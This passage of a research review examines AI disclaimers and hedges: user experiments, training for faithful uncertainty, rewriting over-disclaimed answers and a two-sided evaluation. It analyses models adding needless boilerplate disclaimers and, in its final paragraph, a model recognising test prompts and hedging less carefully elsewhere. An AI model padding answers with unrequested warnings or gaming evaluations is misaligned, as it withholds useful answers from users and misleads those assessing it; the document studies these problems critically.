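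*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) also found that hedges can help people tell good advice from bad. In an experiment on AI advice about moves on a board, hedging cut the acceptance of wrong moves by 20.7 percentage points, though this result was barely significant (p = 0.049). People's ability to distinguish right moves from wrong ones also improved, by 15.9 points.

### The same disclaimer on every answer

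Many chatbots attach a fixed notice to everything they write. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested such a notice with 400 people. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their mind. The researchers selected the advice so that it was wrong about half the time on the logic questions.

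One group saw only the advice, and another saw the same advice followed by a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Participants were randomly assigned to groups and only this sentence differed, so comparing the two groups isolates its effect. The comparison can't show whether the effect would last, because each person saw the sentence only four times.

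Bo and colleagues considered the cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice, and calculated

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. On the logic questions, the results were:

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
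| Advice with disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |

The disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04), which is puzzling because readers can't use a sentence that appears under all advice to decide which advice to doubt. It could still help by prompting people to examine the reasoning and perhaps find the errors themselves. But relative to the time spent on their first answer, the disclaimer group spent about as long on the advice as the group without it.

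The result could also be due to chance. The researchers made nine comparisons on the logic questions, testing three interventions on three measures, and one result at p = 0.04 among nine is weak evidence. The disclaimer also didn't significantly improve participants' overall accuracy. On the bean estimates, it made people move less towards the advice but didn't clearly help them tell good advice from bad. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that a fixed disclaimer makes new readers cautious than that it improves their judgment.

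When highlighting marked the words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability, and so varied with the content, people followed bad advice less often. They also seemed to follow good advice less often, although that change was not significant. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people who saw uncertainty marked on individual tokens agreed with the AI more, and were more confident in their own answers, than people who saw it marked on relations.

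In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) varied where a fixed disclaimer appeared. Fifty-two people read short paragraphs of advice about finance, medicine or AI and gave 378 ratings. Each paragraph had either no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top. Half of the paragraphs also contained persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend". Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the information, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer influenced them.

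The average influence rating was 3.23 for the small disclaimer, 3.26 for the banner and 3.40 for the bold one. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, so the question evidently measured something other than the disclaimer's effect, perhaps a general sense of caution. Placement had no significant effect overall, and the largest difference between placements was about 0.2 standard deviations.

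Persuasive phrases made little difference either. Average trust was 3.90 with them and 3.97 without. But people trusted the medical paragraphs more (4.15) than those on finance (3.85) or AI (3.84), a gap of roughly a third of a standard deviation.

Todkar argues that disclaimers can backfire by making an AI seem honest. One participant reported more confidence in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Trust in the AI paragraphs also stayed above the middle of the scale, but that doesn't show a backfire, because trust might have been higher without the disclaimers. The medical experiment, which had a larger sample, compared answers with and without hedges. Belief in the system's trustworthiness was 3.90 without hedges, 3.86 with first-person hedges and 4.00 with impersonal ones, with no significant differences. Some readers may find disclaimers reassuring,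 but there is little sign that this is the usual reaction. Todkar's participants were also mostly men with advanced degrees, who may not react as other users do.

### What users do and what they report

People in an experiment know that their responses are being studied. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, instead analysed 489,283 real chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. A language model sorted these replies by whether the user accepted the answer by carrying on, checked it by asking for evidence or confirmation, or challenged it by disputing it. Among replies that engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7 per cent were checks or challenges.

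Users checked answers with disclaimers 1.47 times as often as other answers, and challenged them 1.67 times as often, relative to how often they accepted them. For answers with hedges, the figures were only 1.10 and 1.04. For example, if users check 12 other answers for every 100 they accept, they would check about 18 answers with disclaimers for every 100 of those they accept, and about 13 with hedges.

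These figures show that many users don't ignore disclaimers, but not that disclaimers cause the checking. A model may add a disclaimer to a difficult or sensitive answer that the user would have questioned anyway. Biswas and Lin adjusted for factors including the topic of the user's first message, the answer's length and the model, but not for the difficulty of each question. Some challenges may also express annoyance with an unhelpful answer. Partial refusals had an even higher ratio for challenges, 2.09.

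The data also omit any checking that users do outside the conversation. A user who reads a disclaimer, confirms the answer with a search engine and then asks the next question counts as having accepted the answer. The link between disclaimers and checking could therefore be stronger than it appears in the transcripts.

The task also matters. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, users checked slightly more but challenged less when answers were hedged. Someone fixing a program may respond to "this might be a version problem" by asking how to find out, and may have little reason to dispute it.

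Surveys can measure checking that happens outside the conversation, though people may overstate how much they check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Seventy per cent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking its output, 75 per cent said they checked it at least sometimes.

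The medical experiment gives a reason to doubt the second figure. In the groups with AI answers, participants said they had used the linked sources for 64 to 72 per cent of answers, but they opened a link for only 31 to 35 per cent. Some may have relied on the links' titles, as one admitted. Others probably overstated how much they read.

"AI can make mistakes" might have little effect because, going by the first figure, most readers already believe it. Kelley and colleagues also asked people to highlight helpful and unhelpful phrases in sample notices. People who marked "AI can make mistakes" as helpful outnumbered those who marked it as unhelpful by about 1.5 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for "Verify the results". The researchers conclude that developers should avoid vague, repeated warnings. These responses are good evidence of what people like to read, but a reader could dislike a warning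 because it makes them do more work.

### Labels on persuasive text

A frame or disavowal has a different purpose from a hedge. When a model introduces an essay with "Here is the case for a three-storey limit", the reader should not take the essay as the model's advice. The arguments may still persuade the reader, and this needn't be a mistake, since a convincing argument that low buildings let in more sun is just as strong when the model was asked to make it.

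*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested a related kind of label on 1,601 Americans. Participants gave their view of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, then read a message in favour of it and gave their view again. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some participants were told that the author was an "expert AI model", others were told it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

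The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference, increasing support by an estimated 0.11 points compared with no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label is therefore unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the persuasive effect. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief in the label can't explain the result. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

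Other studies have found that such labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written than when identical ones were labelled as human-written. Both can still change minds equally, since Gallegos and colleagues point to earlier evidence that people's ratings of political messages don't necessarily match the messages' effect on their attitudes. Their own experiment measured attitudes directly, but it used policies on which few people had firm views and called the AI an expert, which could have offset any distrust.

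The label in this experiment is closer to a notice of identity, such as "As an AI", than to a disavowal. The result is therefore some evidence that notices of identity do not reduce a persuasive essay's influence, but it does not show whether a disavowal would.

A test of frames and disavowals would need to ask readers separately whether they support the policy, whether they think the model endorses it, and whether they believe the essay's factual claims. A reader could correctly conclude that the model doesn't endorse the three-storey limit, but still be persuaded by the arguments to support it and believe the essay's false claim that a low block can do without a lift. The disclaimer would then have served its purpose without protecting the reader from the false claim.

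### Habituation and learned discounting

Readers who respond to a disclaimer today may stop responding after a few months, through habituation or learned discounting. In habituation, repeated exposure can reduce readers' attention to good disclaimers as well as needless ones. In learned discounting, readers still notice the disclaimer but have rightly concluded that it carries no information.

The council's two models illustrate the difference. The model stands behind 31 per cent of the answers with a disclaimer in the first case, and 77 per cent in the second. Suppose the council switches from the first model to the second without telling a councillor, who then tests eight answers with disclaimers by repeating each question several times. The model turns out to stand behind six of them. That result is much more likely with the second model, by a factor of

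(0.77 / 0.31)⁶ × (0.23 / 0.69)² ≈ 26

The councillor can reasonably stop paying attention to the second model's disclaimers after only eight tests, and loses little by doing so because they carry almost no information. A councillor who stopped noticing the first model's disclaimers through habituation would lose far more.

Readers usually need this kind of feedback to learn to discount disclaimers, whereas they can become habituated to them through exposure alone. They can learn to discount boilerplate without such feedback, because seeing the same sentence under a pancake recipe and a tax calculation shows them that it doesn't distinguish between the two.

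Readers can also keep discounting disclaimers after the reason for doing so is gone. If the councillor has stopped testing answers and the developer then fixes the disclaimers, the councillor would have no new evidence of the change and would go on ignoring them even though they had become useful.

The two processes lead to different predictions:

| | Habituation | Learned discounting |
|---|---|---|
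| Disclaimers appear mostly on doubtful answers | Response still fades | Response stays strong |
| Disclaimers appear at random | Response fades | Response fades once readers get feedback |
| The wording changes but the placement doesn't | Response recovers for a time | Response stays weak once readers see that the placement is the same |
| Readers take a long break | Response recovers at least partly | Response stays weak |
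| Someone asks readers about the disclaimer | They may not remember it | They remember it and call it useless |

A third process, growing trust in the answers themselves, can look like either of these. One person in the survey by Kelley and colleagues used to check AI results but had become more trusting after using AI for an extended period. If models improve, users may check less even when they read every disclaimer and give it proper weight.

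The experiments described so far can't separate these processes. In the medical experiment, people responded to randomly placed hedges, which a reader with enough feedback would learn to ignore. They presumably brought the habit of heeding hedges from conversations with other people, and had little chance to unlearn it in eight questions. The effect therefore reflects how readers respond at first, and it may overstate how strongly they would respond after a year of seeing the same hedges.

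AI paragraphs with a disclaimer banner at the top were rated 3.11, against 3.12 for those with no disclaimer, the smallest effect of any placement. Todkar suggests that familiarity with AI interfaces has already produced "banner blindness", but the study didn't vary how often participants had seen such banners before.

A search found no experiments that show the same people chatbot disclaimers over several sessions. Chatbot studies with repeated sessions are still unusual. *Tailored to you* (2026), which studies how personalised chatbots affect people over repeated interactions, describes itself as one of the first controlled studies of its kind.

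Transcripts could help show whether readers learn to ignore disclaimers, but only if researchers follow the same users. Biswas and Lin found that users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one they engaged with. Most of this came from differences between conversations. Within a conversation, the estimates ranged from −2.9 to +7.6 points, depending on the method and conversation length. A fall in checking across a platform could likewise come from a change in who uses it, even if each user checks as often as before.

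### How far the comparison with security warnings goes

The claim that chatbot users become numb to disclaimers rests on analogy, mainly with security warnings and alarms. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, cites a 2016 paper by Anderson, Vance and colleagues on why the brain habituates to security warnings. Bo and colleagues expect their disclaimer to lose its effect over time, citing alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore unfounded warnings. They think it would work best for new users or in tools that people use only occasionally.

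The analogy with browser security warnings is weak in several places. A security warning typically covers the page until people click something. Somebody who wants to reach the page has a reason to dismiss the warning, and may learn to click without reading. A disclaimer in an answer requires no action, so it doesn't train this reflex. But it is also easier to miss, so its effect could be small from the start and have little room to fade.

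People also get quicker feedback on security warnings. If they click through one and nothing bad seems to happen, they have an immediate, if unreliable, sign that the warning was false. The consequences of trusting a chatbot's answer can take much longer to appear. A programmer finds out within seconds that a suggested command doesn't work, but a councillor may never learn that a rent forecast was wrong. Learned discounting should therefore develop quickly for code and slowly for forecasts, while habituation, which doesn't depend on feedback, could develop equally fast for both.

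A security warning usually looks much the same each time and stands apart from the page it concerns. So does "AI can make mistakes" under a chat window, which is why the analogy with security warnings works best for fixed notices. It works less well for hedges, which vary in wording and are part of the sentences people are trying to understand. A reader who wants to know when a town hall opened can ignore a notice at the bottom of the screen, but has to read "probably in 1911" to find the date.

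Ordinary conversation also suggests that repetition alone doesn't make hedges ineffective. People hear "probably" and "I think" throughout their lives, yet participants in the medical experiment still became more careful when an AI used similar phrases. Van Elswyk's account of hedging suggests that listeners keep responding to hedges because speakers mostly use them when there is a real risk of error. If that is right, careless placement is more likely than frequent use to make readers ignore a model's hedges.

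## What makes disclaimers more informative?

If readers learn to ignore hedges because they are placed carelessly, a model should put them on the claims it is least sure of. Developers can prompt a model to do this, as in *MetaFaith*, though the results are uncertain. They can also train a model to do it, using its repeated answers as a guide.

### Training on the model's own disagreements

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) describe a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They ask a model the same question ten times and take its confidence in each answer to be the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. They then pick a hedge that matches that confidence from a table based on research into how people interpret such words, add it to the answer, and fine-tune the model on the results.

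Suppose a model gives four different dates for the opening of a town hall:

| Answer | Times given | Agreement among the other nine | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 6 | 56% | "likely" |
| 1921 | 2 | 11% | "almost impossible" |
| 1905 | 1 | 0% | "impossible" |
| 1930 | 1 | 0% | "impossible" |

All ten answers go into the training data, so the model should still answer 1911 about six times in ten, but now with "likely". The method takes little work because nobody has to look up the real date. For the same reason, a model that answers 1911 every time will learn to call that date "certain" even if it is wrong.

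Eikema and colleagues trained three open models on 5,654 questions from PopQA and rated their answers with the faithfulness score of Yona and colleagues. Before training, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and 0.55 to 0.59 when told to express uncertainty. After training, they scored 0.71 to 0.79 if another model had worked the hedges into the training sentences, and 0.59 to 0.73 if the researchers had added a separate sentence such as "It is likely." The gains carried over to two other sets of short factual questions, but the researchers didn't test other kinds of tasks.

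The two best models, at 0.78 and 0.79, only just exceed the 0.75 that a constant "maybe" would earn if confidence were evenly spread.

After training with the worked-in hedges, the largest model's accuracy fell from 23.6 to 21.9 per cent on PopQA and from 44.7 to 41.4 per cent on Natural Questions. Eikema and colleagues call such losses minor. But before this training, the model did better when told to express uncertainty, scoring 24.9 and 48.0 per cent. Compared with those scores, the losses are 3.0 and 6.6 points.

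The accuracy count is also lenient, because it accepts any answer that contains the right name. The trained model's reply to one question, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us," would count as correct if Elsley had directed it. About 34 per cent of the model's PopQA answers used "impossible" and another 20 per cent "almost impossible", so users who asked who made a film were often told only that a particular person hadn't. A name that comes up once in ten samples has little support, but it could still be right. "I don't know, but one guess is Bryan Elsley" would express the doubt without denying that he was the director.

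Training also made 94 of the 932 test answers less faithful. The largest drops came where the model was confident but now hedged needlessly.

### Rewarding accurate reports of confidence

Liu and colleagues use reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback, in which the model states its confidence as a number after each sentence. During training, it writes 32 answers to each question, and each answer earns

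faithfulness reward = average of 1 − (stated confidence − measured confidence)²

Measured confidence again comes from agreement among samples. If it is 0.4, a sentence with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns a reward of 0.75, and a sentence with a stated confidence of 0.5 earns 0.99. This reward has a weight of 12. The rewards for being correct and for stating a confidence that fits whether the answer is correct each have a weight of 1. Further rewards cover the format.

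The metacognitive part rewards the model for judging its own reports well. A separate prompt asks it to predict, from 0 to 1, how well its stated confidence matches its real confidence. The researchers compare this prediction with the share of sentences whose stated confidence was within 0.1 of the measured value:

Z = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)²

If an answer is more faithful than the average of its group, training multiplies its lead in faithfulness by 1 + Z. Suppose two answers are equally faithful and every number in both is within 0.1. If the model predicted a match of 0.9 for one and 0.2 for the other, the multipliers are 1.99 and 1.36, so training reinforces the first answer more. Answers below the average get no multiplier, so the model can't gain by correctly predicting that its numbers are bad.

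Afterwards, a second model turns the numbers into words, using phrases that people have rated at about the same level of confidence. The average scores over ten tasks were:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the multiplier | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With metacognitive feedback, as numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
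| With metacognitive feedback, as words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

These scores use a corrected measure that covers only the range of confidence a model shows, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Eikema and colleagues. On this measure, a model that always gives the same hedge, set at the middle of the range, scores at least 0.75, and more if the range is narrow. Liu and colleagues also checked PopQA answers at each level of confidence and found that the trained model was about equally faithful at every level, which a model with an unchanging hedge could not achieve over a wide range.

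Accuracy rose from 31 to 41 per cent for Llama and from 55 to 57 per cent for Qwen, perhaps because correct answers earned a reward. In the same comparison, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning lowered Qwen's accuracy from 55 to 38 per cent, a much larger loss than in the original tests on other models.

The reinforcement learning used only PopQA questions, but the gains extended to mathematics and science. The models had seen examples of these tasks before, because the researchers first fine-tuned them on 200 answers from each of the ten test tasks, with the measured confidence filled in. Without that stage, the scores average about 0.8 for Llama but only 0.69 for Qwen. Llama's skill therefore seems to carry over well to new tasks, while much of Qwen's gain depended on having seen examples of each task.

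Three graduate students preferred the final wording to that of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, an older method, at least 95 per cent of the time for diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. When asked who produced the film *Compliance*, a model trained with the older method replied, "It is very likely that I do not have enough information", which hedges an admission of ignorance. The newer method's answer gave a producer's name, followed by "though I'm not very confident in this answer". The students did not test whether the new wording helps people decide which answers to trust.

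A developer can also rewrite a model's hedges after each answer without changing the model, as in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. The rewritten hedges are only as good as the estimate of confidence, and the most robust estimate tested there requires sampling every answer several times. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists, among other training signals, a reward from a simulated reader, which could favour hedges that people can use.

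Neither training method covers frames or disavowals, because fifty similar essays don't show whether the model endorses any of them. Neither team tried it, but a developer could adapt the first method by asking for the model's view in fresh conversations, then keeping "this does not reflect my view" in the training essays only where those answers show it to be true.

### Rewriting an over-disclaimed answer

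Suppose a councillor asks what would happen to rents if the town limited new buildings to three storeys. In 50 samples, the model predicts higher rents 38 times, with increases from 2 to 30 per cent. All 50 mention that builders could fit fewer flats on each plot and that the streets would get more sun. The councillor receives this answer:

> As an AI, I don't have personal opinions, and I am not an economist. This is purely speculative, but as a thought experiment, a three-storey limit might possibly push rents up, because builders could perhaps fit fewer flats on each plot. It might also let more sun into the streets. This is a complex issue, and the above does not necessarily reflect my view. Please consult a professional before making any decision.

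A better version would be:

> Rents would probably rise, because builders could fit fewer flats on each plot. I can't say by how much, since few towns have tried such a limit and I know of no good data. The streets would get more sun.

| Original wording | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" | Cut | The councillor asked for a forecast |
| "I am not an economist" | Cut | It doesn't show which claim is weak |
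| "This is purely speculative" | Moved to the size of the increase, with a reason | The claim about sun isn't speculative |
| "as a thought experiment" | Cut | The "if" in the question already makes this clear |
| "might possibly" | "would probably" | 38 of 50 samples agree |
| "could perhaps" and "might also" | "could" and "would" | All 50 samples agree |
| "This is a complex issue" | Cut | It commits the model to nothing |
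| "does not necessarily reflect my view" | Cut | The forecast is the model's own answer |
| "Please consult a professional" | Cut | It doesn't specify what kind of professional or what to ask |

The last cut is the most debatable. If the council's decision depends on the size of the increase, the model could suggest asking a housing economist to estimate it.

Giving the reason for the doubt helps the councillor decide what to do next, such as looking for towns that have tried a limit. But a model can produce a plausible reason that has nothing to do with why its answers vary. Neither training method checks for this, though a reader can at least investigate the stated reason.

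In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that marks specific doubtful claims and explains what might be wrong with them. Eighteen people each read two AI-written texts and had to check five items in each. For one text they used U-Lens, and for the other they saw only a label on each sentence showing low, medium or high support. With U-Lens, they finished in 22 minutes instead of 29, and used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on items without errors, compared with 1.75. They also judged more items correctly, 72.5 against 62.5 per cent, but this difference wasn't significant.

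U-Lens also ranked the claims and suggested how to check them, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the explanations. Eight participants found that the explanations overlapped or had too much information. Another drawback resembles the implied truth effect. One participant said that if an error were in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence".

### Should a model drop a frame that the request makes obvious?

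The councillor didn't need "as a thought experiment", and both OpenAI and Anthropic let a model omit a frame when the request makes it obvious. The main objection is that people may read the text without seeing the request. The neighbour receives the essay by email, for example, and a newspaper might quote a single sentence of it. AI agents can have the same problem. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes chains of agents in which each receives only the previous agent's text, with no record of its source or how confident the previous agent was. The next agent could then report an essay written on request as a finding.

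An opening disclaimer often gets lost when someone copies only a later part of the answer. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) found that AI summaries often drop a note that a claim is unverified, and that putting the note back only partly restores caution in the next program that reads the summary.

Suppose users forward 50 of 1,000 essays, and 30 of those lose their opening line. A disclaimer of endorsement at the top of every essay would then reach 20 strangers who might need it and 1,000 users who already know what they asked for. If those users learn to skip the opening line, they may miss a warning there that an essay's rent figures are out of date.

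This dispute is mostly about frames and disavowals. Readers can't tell from a request for an essay which facts in the essay are doubtful, so a model should hedge those facts either way. A hedge in the same sentence as the fact is also the most likely to be copied along with it.

Whether a text needs a frame depends on who takes responsibility for it. If the councillor signs and publishes the essay, the neighbour can fairly treat it as the councillor's opinion, and a note about the model's view would only confuse the neighbour. The case for a frame is strongest when nobody adopts the text, as when a town's website publishes essays automatically. The frame should then be part of the sentences, because "Supporters of the limit argue that low streets are sunnier" remains framed when somebody quotes it, whereas an opening line such as "Here is the case for a limit" informs only readers who see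 the top of the page. This wording makes an essay less persuasive, so it seems best to omit the frame by default and add it for text that will appear without an author. The model often lacks information about where its text will appear, but the business that runs the website can include that information in the model's instructions.

### Labels outside the text

Labels beside the text could inform readers without cluttering it, but people may rely on them instead of checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* describes an experiment with 192 people in which one group answered medical questions using a diagram that gave an uncertainty figure for each step of the AI's reasoning. They clicked on a source for about 32 per cent of questions and searched the web for 25 per cent, compared with 56 and 34 per cent in the group without uncertainty marks. They were no more accurate, and neither were the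 groups that saw marks on single words or one figure for the whole answer.

The AI model produced the figures itself and could give high confidence to a wrong answer, so better estimates might have helped more. The task may also explain why U-Lens seemed more useful. Its users had to make five checks, so the marks could change only where they looked, whereas people in the medical experiment could skip checking.

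When text passes between programs, developers could put the model's confidence in metadata, which accompanies the text without being part of it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that standard interfaces pass on an agent's decision but discard its uncertainty, and proposes a separate channel for it. Such a channel would suit the sentence-by-sentence numbers from Liu and colleagues, which programs would receive while people see the hedges. But the metadata would usually be lost when somebody pastes the text into an email, and it helps only if the receiving program acts on it.

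### An evaluation with matched prompts

A test that penalises only missing disclaimers encourages boilerplate. *DistressBench* (2026), which evaluates how models support people in a crisis, includes disclaimers among its criteria. The median model met only 8.3 per cent of the disclaimer criteria, perhaps partly because every scoring guide initially included them automatically. Removing them raised models' overall scores by at most 0.039, but the earlier RLHF example shows that training can turn even a small reward into a strong habit.

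Tests with matched prompts can penalise models both for omitting a needed disclaimer and for adding an unneeded one. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) put the same mental health cases to 41 models in the words of a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. The models said they weren't qualified to give medical advice in 14 per cent of answers to caregivers and patients, and 6 per cent of answers to clinicians. Rates varied widely between models, with 21 including this disclaimer in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 91 per cent. These figures show that disclaimers vary with who asks, but not which answers needed one. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) comes closer to a two-sided test. It penalises models for offering sympathy when a user needs advice, but includes control cases where sympathy without advice is the right response.

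An evaluation of disclaimers could use pairs like these:

| | Disclaimer needed | Disclaimer not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | A factual question on which the model's samples disagree | A similar question on which they agree |
| Frame | An essay for a website that publishes it automatically | The same essay for a debating student |
| Disavowal | An essay the model disagrees with, for a user who takes it as advice | The same essay for a user who knows it is one-sided |

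People would have to agree in advance on which prompts in the last two rows need a disclaimer, and drop the pairs they can't agree on. The score would be

score = 1 − needless rate − missing rate

The needless rate is the share of prompts in the right-hand column that get a disclaimer, and the missing rate is the share in the left-hand column that don't. With the error rates of the council's three models, the scores would be:

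| | Needless | Missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Second model | 80% | 5% | 0.15 |
| Third model | 40% | 1% | 0.59 |
| Always adds a disclaimer | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Never adds a disclaimer | 0% | 100% | 0 |

A council might still prefer the third model for questions about balconies, so developers should publish both rates as well as the score. They should also count a needed disclaimer as present only if it is the right kind and covers the right claim. A model that put "this may be inaccurate" under every answer would then score −1. That is harsh but reasonable, because the notice takes up space without identifying anything specific.

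Model judges could do most of the grading. *Jagged Judges* (2026) provides a prompt for checking whether an answer contains opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats. The prompt would need editing, because an opposing argument isn't always a disclaimer. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) uses the majority vote of three judges. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was about 0.98 on whether a model had refused a task, but only 0.75 to 0.80 on whether it had added a disclaimer. People should therefore check a sample of the grades.

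Even a perfect score would leave some problems undetected. A model that always gives the same wrong date for the town hall would pass the hedging test by stating it plainly. A model might recognise the paired prompts as a test and place its disclaimers less carefully elsewhere. The score also doesn't measure whether readers notice the disclaimers, understand them as intended, or still pay attention to them after several months.
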